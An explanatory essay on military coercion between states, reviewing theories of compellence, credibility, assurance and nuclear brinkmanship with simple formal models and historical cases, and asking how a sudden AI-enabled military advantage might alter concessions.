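# Threats of Military Strikes and Concessions Between Powerful States: When Governments Back Down, and What a Sudden AI Advantage Would Change

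## What it means to coerce a state with the threat of strikes

Military coercion is the use of threats or limited force to change another state's decisions. For example, a government may demand that a rival withdraw its troops from a province or dismantle a weapons programme, and threaten to attack with missiles or aircraft if the rival refuses. The state making the demand is called the challenger, and the state receiving it is called the target. The challenger often threatens kinetic strikes, which physically destroy things with missiles, bombs or drones, unlike cyberattacks. It usually prefers not to launch them, because it wants something that only the target's government can hand over.

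### Brute force and the power to hurt

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates two uses of armed force. An army can seize, hold, block or disarm, which Schelling called brute force and which requires only enough strength to overcome the opponent's. An army can also hurt people, which gains nothing directly but gives the victim a reason to behave differently. Coercion exploits this "power to hurt". In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, an officer can disable a man with a blow, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and eases when he complies.

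A threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, whereas brute force works by being used, so the amount of damage is a poor guide to whether coercion took place. Schelling pointed out that the threat of violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, even though Denmark came through it almost unharmed by European standards. Brute force also cannot achieve aims that require the victim's cooperation. Air strikes can destroy a laboratory, but they cannot make its owners admit inspectors or refrain from building another elsewhere.

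The same bombs can be seen as a source of pain or as a practical obstacle. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 were pure pain to Londoners, but Churchill was not going to be coerced by a few casualties, and to him they were a cause of inefficiency because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. Soldiers tend to dislike thinking of force as coercion. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), a primer for practitioners in the *Texas National Security Review*, the word "coercion" has overtones of blackmail for many officers, and few of them see killing and dying as a form of communication.

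### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means threatening a state to keep it from doing something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for the more active kind of threat, which aims to make a state do something, stop something or give something up. In *The Art of Commitment*, he explained the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters, since whoever comes along must decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because he has to go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

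The challenger that compels therefore has to make the first move and set some kind of deadline, with enough time for the target to comply but not so much that it has no need to. A demand to "go back" must also specify how far, which a demand to "stop where you are" does not. The target also has more trouble hiding that it gave in. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island that its Nationalist enemies held, but Moscow could hardly pretend in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

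*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists other reasons why scholars expect compellence to be harder than deterrence. Giving in may invite further demands, it humiliates the government, and people seem to resist a loss more stubbornly than they pursue a gain.

The two sides may disagree about whether a threat is deterrent or compellent. Washington regarded its warnings to China in the 1950s as deterrence, in defence of Taiwan. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that from Beijing's side the warnings were compellent, because they aimed to make China accept the division of its country. Sechser avoids the dispute by counting a threat as compellent only if it demands a physical change to the status quo. That makes the counting consistent, but it doesn't capture how the target feels about the demand, which may decide how it responds.

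Usage also varies. *Assumption #2* (Borghard 2021), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reserves "coercion" for compellence, while Schelling and Sechser also use it for deterrence. The political scientist Alexander George preferred the narrower term "coercive diplomacy," which *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George and Simons, 2nd ed., 1994) applies only to defensive efforts to make an opponent stop or reverse something it has begun. The book uses "blackmail" for threats meant to extract something new from a victim.

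### Punishment and denial

A challenger can threaten to hurt the target, which is called punishment, or to defeat its military plan, which is called denial. Borghard describes punishment as inflicting harm that outweighs whatever the target hoped to gain, typically harm to its civilians or economy. British aircraft used punishment against Arabian tribes in the 1920s and 1930s, bombing villages after telling the inhabitants what they had to do to be spared. Denial lowers the target's hopes of winning. If bombing cuts an army off from fuel and ammunition, its government may drop an offensive because it can no longer succeed, even if its civilians have suffered little.

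Governments do not always know which of the two they are attempting. Schelling noted that nobody made quite clear whether the blockades of the two world wars were meant to make life unbearable for the enemy's people or to weaken its forces.

### The two halves of a threat

Schelling gives the example of the threat "One more step and I shoot", which can deter only if the listener also understands that he will be safe if he stops. This second part of the threat is the assurance, a stated or implied promise to spare the target if it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, calls an attempt at coercion "balanced" when the target can believe both the threat and the assurance, and argues that the attempt is less likely to succeed if either is not credible.

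A little algebra makes this exact. Let *c* be what compliance costs the target and *h* the harm that strikes would do. Let *p* be the probability, in the target's eyes, that strikes follow a refusal; this is the credibility of the threat. Let *q* be the probability that strikes, or something equally bad, follow even if it complies. A target that simply minimises its expected losses gives in when

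*c* + *qh* < *ph*, or in other words *c* < (*p* − *q*)*h*.

How much the target will concede depends on the gap between *p* and *q*. If *h* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, the target will give up anything worth less than 7 to it. If *q* rises to 0.6, it will give up only what is worth less than 2, even though the threat is just as believable.

Deterrence keeps *q* low almost by itself, since each day without a strike confirms that a target that stays put is safe. A challenger that compels has to promise that it will not demand more after the first concession, and it can do little to prove this in advance. Borghard adds that the steps a state takes to make its threat credible can undermine this reassurance.

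### From partial concession to surrender

A target can refuse a demand, meet part of it, or comply in full. It can also go further and surrender, giving up the means to resist whatever the challenger asks next. Sechser codes the first three responses and leaves out threats between states already at war. Surrender has mostly come at the end of a war, as in France in 1940, when the army had collapsed and the victor could bargain by threatening violence against a defenceless country.

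The significance of a target's response depends on the demand. George and Simons distinguish three types of demand: to stop short of a goal (type A), to undo what has been done (type B), and to change the target's own government (type C). A government may give up far less by fully complying with a type A demand than by going halfway on type C. It can also use a partial concession to avoid meeting the full demand. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the George H. W. Bush administration feared what journalists called its "nightmare scenario", in which Iraq would announce a partial withdrawal from Kuwait to weaken the pressure on it and keep some of its gains.

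Researchers reach different totals depending on where they draw the line on this scale. Sechser found full compliance in 87 of 210 compellent threats, or 41.4%. He records separately the cases in which a challenger took by force what its threat had failed to get, as when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after Iraq refused to leave. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in the *Appendix* to their book on nuclear weapons and coercive diplomacy, use three definitions of success. The strictest requires the target to meet every demand without the challenger using any force. Another allows limited force, as long as the target suffers fewer than 100 deaths. The third counts a threat as successful if the target met any demand.

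The choice of cases matters as much. George and Simons judged two of their seven American cases clear successes. In a presentation at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the political scientist Robert Art put the success rate of more recent American attempts at 20%. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found a rate of 30% for nuclear compellence. These figures are compatible because they describe different sets of threats. All of them probably miss some of the clearest successes. Sechser, for example, counts only explicit demands, which leaves out cases where a state is so frightening that others give way before it asks.

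### George's conditions for success

George and Simons compared seven attempts by the United States to coerce another state. They counted Laos in 1961–62 and the Cuban Missile Crisis as successes, and Japan in 1941, North Vietnam in 1965 and Iraq in 1990–91 as failures. They judged Libya and Nicaragua in the 1980s ambiguous. They concluded that eight conditions favour the challenger.

| Condition | What it requires | A case that illustrates it |
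|---|---|---|
| Clear objective | The challenger knows what it wants and asks for it consistently | North Vietnam: Washington was addressing several audiences at once, and its demands on Hanoi stayed opaque |
| Strong motivation | The challenger cares enough to accept the costs and risks | Laos: after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, Kennedy needed to show resolve |
| Asymmetry of motivation | The target believes that the challenger cares more about the issue than it does itself | North Vietnam: Hanoi had national unification at stake |
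| Sense of urgency | The target believes that it must answer soon | Iraq: the coalition set a date, but Saddam Hussein may not have taken it as urgent |
| Strong leadership | Leaders control their own officials and forces | Japan: a mid-level American official turned a loosely worded policy into a full oil embargo |
| Support at home and abroad | The challenger's public, legislature and allies back the effort | Nicaragua: Congress, the public and foreign governments largely opposed it |
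| Fear of escalation | The target expects something worse than compliance if it holds out | Cuba: Moscow saw American forces massing for stronger action |
| Clear settlement terms | Both sides know what will end the crisis and how to verify it | Laos: Kennedy agreed in advance to some features of a neutral Laos |

George and Simons give most weight to four conditions for success: the terms are clear, and the target believes that the challenger is more motivated, that the demand is urgent and that refusing risks escalation. Laos and Cuba met all four, and no other case they studied clearly met more than one. The challenger can influence the target's beliefs through what it demands and what it offers. In both Laos and Cuba, Kennedy succeeded with demands that avoided vital Soviet interests, and he added substantial concessions.

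Urgency and fear can also backfire. In 1941 the United States cut off the oil that Japan's forces depended on while demanding that Japan leave China. Japan's leaders understood the pressure, but they decided that a highly risky war was better than compliance and attacked Pearl Harbor. An ultimatum, which combines a demand, a time limit and a threat, carries other risks. The target may think it is a bluff, find it too humiliating to accept, or weaken it with a partial concession.

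George and Simons do not claim that any condition is necessary or sufficient, and seven cases, all American, could not show that. The list is also hard to use for prediction, because a government in a crisis can rarely tell what its opponent believes. George warned against explaining a failure afterwards by saying the threat was not potent enough, which is circular without evidence of how the target reached its decision. The list is still used. In June 2026, The Indian Express (2026) applied it to American pressure on Iran and judged that the threats lacked credibility because the United States did not consistently back them with action.

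### When the target can hit back

For most of history, an army had to win before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's people. Schelling called military victory "the price of admission". The loser could not do the same to the winner. Nuclear weapons changed this, because a state whose army is losing can still use them to destroy the cities of the state that is beating it.

The target can retaliate only if its weapons survive. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. States seek it by putting missiles on submarines, moving launchers around on trucks, and protecting the communications that carry the order to fire. A counterforce strike is meant to destroy those weapons before the target can use them. If the target has 300 warheads and the strike destroys 97% of them, nine remain, which may be enough to destroy nine cities.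 The target therefore does not have to match the challenger or be able to defeat it. But retaliation would probably bring about the target's own destruction, so its promise to retaliate is more believable as an answer to an attack on the nation's survival than to a few conventional strikes on a remote base.

Sechser, reviewing later research, remarks that powerful states, and especially the United States, have a surprisingly poor record at coercive diplomacy. Greater strength should help a challenger win concessions, because it can do more harm (*h*) and may be more likely to carry out its threat (*p*). One possible reason for the poor record is that *q* rises too, since a state strong enough to enforce one demand is strong enough to enforce the next. Artificial intelligence could help or hinder coercion. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence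 for Deterrence*, argues that faster and more autonomous weapons may make threats of punishment more credible, but may also undermine reassurance if nobody can stop the punishment once it has begun.

Military balances have usually shifted over years, which gives a threatened state time to build up its forces, hide them or find allies. If one side's capability jumps within months while the other can still hit back, with nuclear weapons or by other means, the question is whether the weaker state would concede and how close to surrender it would come. It might instead decide, as Japan did in 1941, that fighting now is better than complying.

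## What makes a threat believable: models of crisis bargaining

If a target trusts the challenger's assurance completely, *q* is zero and the rule for conceding shortens to

*p* × *D* > *C*,

where *p* is still the credibility of the threat, and *D* and *C* stand for the damage from strikes and the cost of conceding. If *C* is 10 and *D* is 100, any *p* above 10% should be enough. That looks like an easy test for a powerful state to pass, yet fewer than half of the compellent threats in Sechser's count won full compliance.

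Some targets refuse because they distrust the assurance. A target may also refuse because it thinks the threat is a bluff, or because the challenger has misjudged how much the target would lose by conceding. Most crisis bargaining theory is about why governments cannot clear up such misunderstandings by talking.

### Critical risk

The economist Daniel Ellsberg studied threats at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the late 1950s. In a 1959 lecture, which RAND printed in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, he described a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept the outcome or punish the victim. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat more believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it would lose by backing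 down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler achieved by being irrational.

Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) for the probability at which a decision-maker is indifferent between two options. For the target of a demand, that threshold is *C*/*D*, or 10% in the example. Ellsberg himself applied the idea to a government deciding whether to launch a surprise nuclear attack or wait and risk suffering one. Its critical risk is

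(value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of striking second).

Suppose peace is worth 0 to the Soviet Union, striking first −40 and striking second −100. Moscow should wait as long as it puts the chance of an American attack below 40%. Ellsberg then considered a proposal to base exposed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. Few of them would survive a Soviet surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they could do great damage if the United States fired first. If they lowered the value of striking second to −200, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 40% to 20%. Moscow would also have more reason to expect an American attack. A weapon useful mainly for striking first can therefore frighten a rival into attacking rather than conceding.

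### Why talk is cheap

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments fail to find it. He imagined two states bargaining over $100. If each has an even chance of winning it all, and war costs each of them $20, then fighting is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than war. But if both are certain they will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

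Rational governments could correct such over-optimism by comparing what they know, but they don't, because each gains by misrepresenting its private information about its forces, its plans and the losses it would accept. A weak state wants to look strong, and a strong one may want to hide its strength until it attacks.

War can also break out when both sides agree about who would win. Suppose the challenger in Fearon's example doesn't know whether war would cost the target $20 or only $5. If the cost is $20, the target will let the challenger take up to $70. If it is $5, the target will fight if the challenger takes more than $55. If the challenger thinks there is a 75% chance that the cost is $20, demanding $70 is worth $60 to it on average (a 75% chance of $70 and a 25% chance of a war worth $30). Demanding $55, which the target would accept in either case, is worth only $55. A rational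 challenger therefore demands $70, despite the 25% risk of war.

So a refusal does not prove that the challenger blundered, and greater power need not produce more compliance. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Beardsley objected that states in a stronger bargaining position are likely to raise their demands. A challenger whose power suddenly grew might win much bigger concessions but be refused just as often.

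Fearon showed that announcing it would fight does not help a target if it loses nothing by doing so. If challengers asked for less whenever a target sounded determined, every target would sound determined, and challengers would learn nothing. Challengers have the same problem, since one that is bluffing can issue the same threat as one that is not.

Fearon's main example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor was concealing how firmly he backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany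 found it harder to back off.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how hard it can be to prove a hidden military advantage. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised, and its chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of Japan's war plan would have helped Russia to counter it.

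An advantage in AI could be just as hard to demonstrate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that other states might not notice a leap in America's ability to process intelligence with AI. A target that hadn't noticed would have no reason to raise its estimate of *p* or *D*. Fearon observed that a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others think.

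### Tying hands and sinking costs

A threat is informative when a bluffer would not want to make it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to achieve this. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they back down, or sink costs by spending resources up front that they can't recover whatever happens.

Suppose a challenger would gain 20 from carrying out its strikes but lose 30. Striking would leave it 10 worse off, so the target can ignore the threat. But if the leader has promised action so publicly that he would lose 15 by backing down, striking is the better choice and the threat is credible. Sinking costs, such as by spending 15 to move troops, does not change which choice is better later, because the money is gone either way. It does show that the prize matters to the challenger, since a state that valued it at only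 10 would not spend 15 on a bluff.

Military moves often both sink costs and tie a government's hands. Moving an army to the border costs money, but it also leaves the army better placed to fight. Slantchev argues that scholars who treated mobilisation purely as a sunk cost were too quick to dismiss it as a signal. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of signal, one whose costs fall due in instalments and one whose costs the sender can later reduce. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a threat more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

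The best-known way for leaders to tie their hands is through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then failing to carry it out. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs grow as the confrontation continues. Leaders who escalate despite these costs show that they mean their threats. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage, because voters can remove a leader who bluffs. Audience costs can also cause a war if both leaders have escalated too far to back down by the time either learns how determined the other is.

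Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for evidence of audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders preferred vague warnings that left them a way out, as when the Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader had kept his word, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also argue that authoritarian governments, the usual targets of democratic threats, do not see audience costs as the theory assumes, so a president's public promise may be less convincing in Beijing or Moscow than the theory predicts.

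If leaders avoid bluffing because they fear audience costs, historians will rarely see a leader suffer them, so case histories can miss their effect. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) uses a formal model and reports that audience costs do make opponents back down. They also encourage states to start more disputes, because leaders know that they will have this advantage.

### Threats that nobody would choose to carry out

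If both sides have a second-strike capability, a deliberate nuclear attack is suicidal. Each state can make *D* enormous, but the other has good reason to think *p* is near zero. Theorists often compare the situation to chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves first loses. The illustrative numbers below show what the first driver gains or loses.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
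|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0 | −10 |
| **First driver goes straight** | +10 | −100 |

With these payoffs, the first driver should go straight only if the chance that the other does so is below 10%. A driver's best tactic is to make the other certain that he cannot swerve, for instance by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this, they crash. The nuclear equivalent of throwing out the wheel would be an automatic launch system.

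In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) offered a less drastic solution, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war, but it can take steps that make one more likely to start by accident or through loss of control. Schelling pictured two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge and dance about on loose gravel until the other gives way. In this tactic, called brinkmanship, each side raises a shared risk of disaster to make the other concede.

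Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let *w* be what a state gains by prevailing, *s* what it loses by submitting and *d* what it loses in a nuclear disaster. Running a risk *r* in order to prevail is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and submitting is worth −*s*. Setting the two equal gives the largest risk that the state would accept, which Powell called its resolve:

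*R* = (*w* + *s*) ÷ (*w* + *d*).

A target that only wants to keep what it has gains nothing new by prevailing, so *w* is 0. If *s* is 10 and *d* is 100, its resolve is 10%, the same as under the simple concession rule. A state that also stands to gain 10 by prevailing would accept a risk of about 18%.

The crisis then resembles an auction in which the states bid with risk instead of money. The state willing to run the greater risk wins, but both bear the risk reached when the loser drops out. A state that knows it has less resolve should therefore give way before there is any danger. Powell concluded that crises arise only when the states are unsure which has more resolve, and that the danger is greatest when they are most unsure. Even then, states bid cautiously. In his illustration, each side thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose resolve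 is 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%.

If everyone can see that a sudden shift in power has settled who would hold out longer, the weaker side should concede without a crisis. If only the stronger side believes this, both may refuse to concede, each expecting the other to give in.

Powell's theory is consistent with leaders' obvious fear of nuclear war. The states in his model are reluctant to raise the risk of war, and do so only because they are even more reluctant to lose. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials in the Cuban Missile Crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone coldly deciding to start it, and that they manipulated this risk to pressure Moscow.

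A harder problem is that someone must still decide to launch missiles after an accident. When Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, Kennedy had to decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that chance comes partly from the leaders themselves. Under stress, they may overreact to an accident, lose their temper after a humiliation or misread the actions of a subordinate on the other side. A rival who knows this has reason to be afraid even if the leader remains in full control of the weapons. Their account explains how the threat can still be believable, but it makes the risk much harder to adjust than the climbers' steps towards the edge.

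Governments may also dislike the tactic too much to use it. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, that leaders prefer to keep control and often pass up chances to exploit their nuclear weapons, even when this means political defeat.

### Power against risk

In brinkmanship models, states usually compete only in how much risk they will run, so it makes no difference which of them would win a battle. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, pointed out that this is largely an assumption, and that leaders in some crises have faced a trade-off between power and risk, because sending more forces improves a challenger's chances on the battlefield but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. In his model, a challenger uses less force when the defender probably has more resolve. A sharper trade-off makes intense fighting less likely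 but low-level fighting more likely, a pattern known as the stability–instability paradox.

A strong challenger will therefore look for ways to apply power without much extra risk. One is what *Threading the Needle* (2025) calls a limited conventional option, a non-nuclear operation that can succeed without crossing the lines likely to trigger nuclear escalation. Seizing an island might qualify, unlike marching on the capital. The paper argues that having an effective option of this kind is one of two conditions for coercing a nuclear-armed state with conventional threats.

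Military superiority could also reduce the risk by shortening the war. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange builds up for as long as the fighting lasts, and that evenly matched armies fight longest. If *m* is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

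*n* ÷ (*n* + *α*/[*m*(1 − *m*)]),

where *n* measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents and *α* how quickly conventional wars end. With *n* = 0.4 and *α* = 1, an even contest has a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side is 95% certain to win, the chance is about 2%. Schram uses this logic to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively, when Powell's model would lead one to expect restraint.

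On this view, a leap in conventional power might make threats against a nuclear-armed state more credible, because the challenger could expect a short war. But Schram's result applies only to disputes that neither side considers worth a deliberate nuclear strike. He also leaves for later research whether a larger opening attack or faster decision-making raises the nuclear risk. An AI-enabled campaign could well involve both, so relying on the lower figure would be unwise.

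### Resolve, nuclear superiority and reputation

Scholars disagree about which of these quantities decides a contest between nuclear powers. Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis stressed resolve, arguing that once both sides can destroy each other, extra warheads add little and the side that cares more about the issue should prevail. As an example, Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation.

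Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, accepts that crises are contests of resolve but argues that nuclear superiority increases a state's resolve. The state with the larger arsenal can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run greater risks. In Powell's formula, cutting *d* from 100 to 50 raises resolve from 10% to 20%. Jervis in effect replies that superiority hardly changes *d*. If a war would destroy a country's main cities either way, knowing that the enemy would suffer even more will not make its leaders much bolder. Statistical tests of the effect of nuclear superiority have given conflicting results.

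Powell's analysis of missile defence suggests that Kroenig's argument would have most force when a state's defences are very good. He expected defences to make a small nuclear state more likely to back down, but only modestly unless the defences were very good. Unless they were extremely effective, they would also probably raise the risk of a nuclear strike on the United States, because Washington would press harder in a crisis. A small technical lead over a nuclear-armed rival might therefore win few concessions while adding considerable danger.

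Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that nuclear weapons help a challenger much, because the weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, using them would provoke an international backlash, and the challenger's survival is rarely at stake.

Governments also worry about how a retreat today will look in the next crisis. Schelling thought a country's reputation for action was among the few things worth fighting over, and observed that a state that publicly declines a game of chicken has already played and lost. Fearon's model gives a reason for this concern, since rivals who cannot observe a state's willingness to fight may infer it from its past actions. Fearon notes that some writers explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, and that a small nation may fight a losing war to show it is hard to subdue.

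Daryl Press rejected this view in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the challenger has the power to carry it out without unacceptable harm to itself and whether its interests justify doing so, and that they give little weight to its past behaviour. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines pass during the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, yet Press found that Western officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear power grew. Jonathan Mercer had reached a related conclusion in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that people tend to explain an enemy's firmness by its character but its retreats by its circumstances, so a state that backs down does not easily acquire a reputation for weakness among its enemies.

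Anne Sartori, in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), defended a narrower kind of reputation, one for honesty. She argued that a state caught bluffing has more trouble convincing its rivals in later disputes, which gives it a reason to be honest. This can be true even if Press is right that power and interests matter most, because officials who cannot measure those directly still need some evidence of them.

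A sudden military advantage would make that evidence scarcer. A state's conduct in earlier crises reveals little about what it would do with a weapon it did not have then. Press's alternative requires the target to estimate a capability the challenger may be keeping secret.

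## Why states refuse threats they believe: assurance, reputation and shifting power

A government can be sure that a threat is real and still refuse, because it expects to suffer whatever it does. Once *q*, the chance of being struck or squeezed again after complying, goes back into the rule for conceding, the target gives in only if

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *C*.

Suppose again that *C* is 10, *D* is 100 and *p* is 90%. A target that trusted the challenger would concede. But if it puts *q* at 85%, it loses 10 by conceding and cuts its expected loss from strikes by only 5, so it refuses. Doubling the damage to 200 would only make it indifferent between conceding and refusing. If strikes were certain after a refusal and *q* stayed at 85%, the target would concede, but the steps that make a threat more certain tend to raise *q* as well.

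### The assurance dilemma

A challenger with a stronger military is more likely to punish a refusal, but there is also less to stop it from attacking a target that has complied. The challenger could reassure the target by locking its weapons away, but then the target might stop fearing them. The political scientist Reid Pauly named this trade-off and examines it in *The Assurance Dilemma*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). American governments seem to focus mostly on threats. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, the book's introduction, the National Security Strategies published since 1987 contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances.

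Pauly gives several reasons why a target might fear punishment even after complying, although strikes are costly and the challenger would already have what it asked for. The challenger may have decided on war and be using diplomacy as cover, as Japan did in late 1941. It may also want to make an example of the target. In 1975, after Cambodia had released the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger still called for air strikes to discourage other hostage-takers.

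Even a sincere challenger may punish a target that has complied. If it backs two demands with the same sanctions, a target that meets only one gets no relief. Allies or legislators who want more, whom Pauly calls spoilers, may also punish the target on their own. In 1757, for example, a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry and let it leave, but France's Native allies, who had fought for plunder, attacked the retreating column. A concession can also incriminate the target, because a state that admits to a secret weapons programme may convince its enemies that it is hiding more.

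Ransomware shows how much an attacker's promise to restore files matters when nobody doubts the threat. In 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry virus to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each computer. Victims had little reason to think paying would bring their files back. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, reports that only about 300 had paid after a week.

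### Four nuclear programmes

Pauly tested the idea on attempts to stop states from building nuclear weapons. Of the 21 attempts he counts, 15 (71%) won some concession. That is about twice the usual rate for coercion, but it includes concessions that later collapsed. Pauly does not treat the rate as evidence for his theory. His evidence comes from what leaders in four countries believed when they chose to concede or refuse.

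South Africa called off a nuclear test in 1977 after other governments showed how much they knew about its preparations. It then defied demands to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built six bombs. Its leaders took the threat of sanctions seriously, but they expected the sanctions to last as long as apartheid did, so they saw nothing to gain by signing. The Reagan administration tried to keep the nuclear dispute separate from apartheid until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. South Africa dismantled its bombs starting in 1989, but Pauly accepts that the main reason was the approaching end of white rule, so the dismantling is weak evidence for his argument.

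Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War and let inspectors in, but disclosed only what it thought they already knew. As the decade went on, Saddam Hussein concluded that compliance would never end the sanctions. He told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American forces later captured recordings of these meetings, which are unusually good evidence of what he believed. A leader who has decided to refuse has a strong reason to say in public that nothing would satisfy the enemy, but less reason to say it to his own staff.

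Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and many people credit the invasion of Iraq that year. Pauly found that the invasion, and later Saddam's capture, led Muammar Qaddafi to ask for more assurances before he would disarm. To reassure him, Britain and the United States kept potential spoilers out of the talks and showed him intelligence from the black-market network that had supplied him, so that he knew a confession would tell them little new. Eight years later, British and American air power helped rebels overthrow him.

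Iran fits less neatly, because in 2003 it scaled back its work on weapons out of fear of an American attack, although nobody had tried to reassure it. The inequality allows for this, since a target that faces more damage needs less assurance. With *p* at 90% and *C* at 10, a target facing damage of 100 will concede if *q* is below 80%, and one facing damage of 1,000 will concede if *q* is below 89%. Iran's concession was also partial, since it moved to work that was easier to deny. It accepted much clearer limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and legislation had limited Congress's power to block relief. Israel's threats had been most credible before then, which is hard to explain if threats alone produce concessions. The United States left the deal in 2018.

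### Does more power help?

Despite the assurance dilemma, greater military power can still make a target more likely to comply. Cebul and colleagues measured how power affects belief in both threats and assurances in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.2. Overall, it made respondents less willing to resist.

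But the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so *p* could still rise substantially. Cebul and colleagues point out that when a threat is already highly credible, extra power may add little credibility and still damage the assurance. The United States may often be in that position when it threatens weak states.

### Goliath's curse

If a target also fears for its reputation, it loses more by conceding. A challenger could make up for that loss by demanding less or by offering something in return. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the loss, so they offer too little and their threats fail.

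Sechser's example is the Soviet demand for Finnish territory in 1939. Stalin wanted land, islands and a naval base to protect Leningrad from a German attack. As Sechser recounts in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw this as a test of how much they would concede and refused to go along with it. Stalin softened some demands but rejected Finland's counter-offers because he believed Finland would not dare to fight. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war that followed, and Finland ceded more than Stalin had originally demanded.

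Beardsley's point that stronger states ask for more also helps explain refusals. In Fearon's $100 example, war would cost the challenger $20, and it did best with the risky demand of $70. If war would cost it $50 instead, demanding $70 would be worth only $52.50 on average, and it would do better with the safe demand of $55. The stronger challenger is therefore refused a quarter of the time, but it still gains more on average than the weaker one, which always gets what it asks for. Sechser also infers from this logic that threats should succeed more often against targets known to be determined, because challengers demand less of them.

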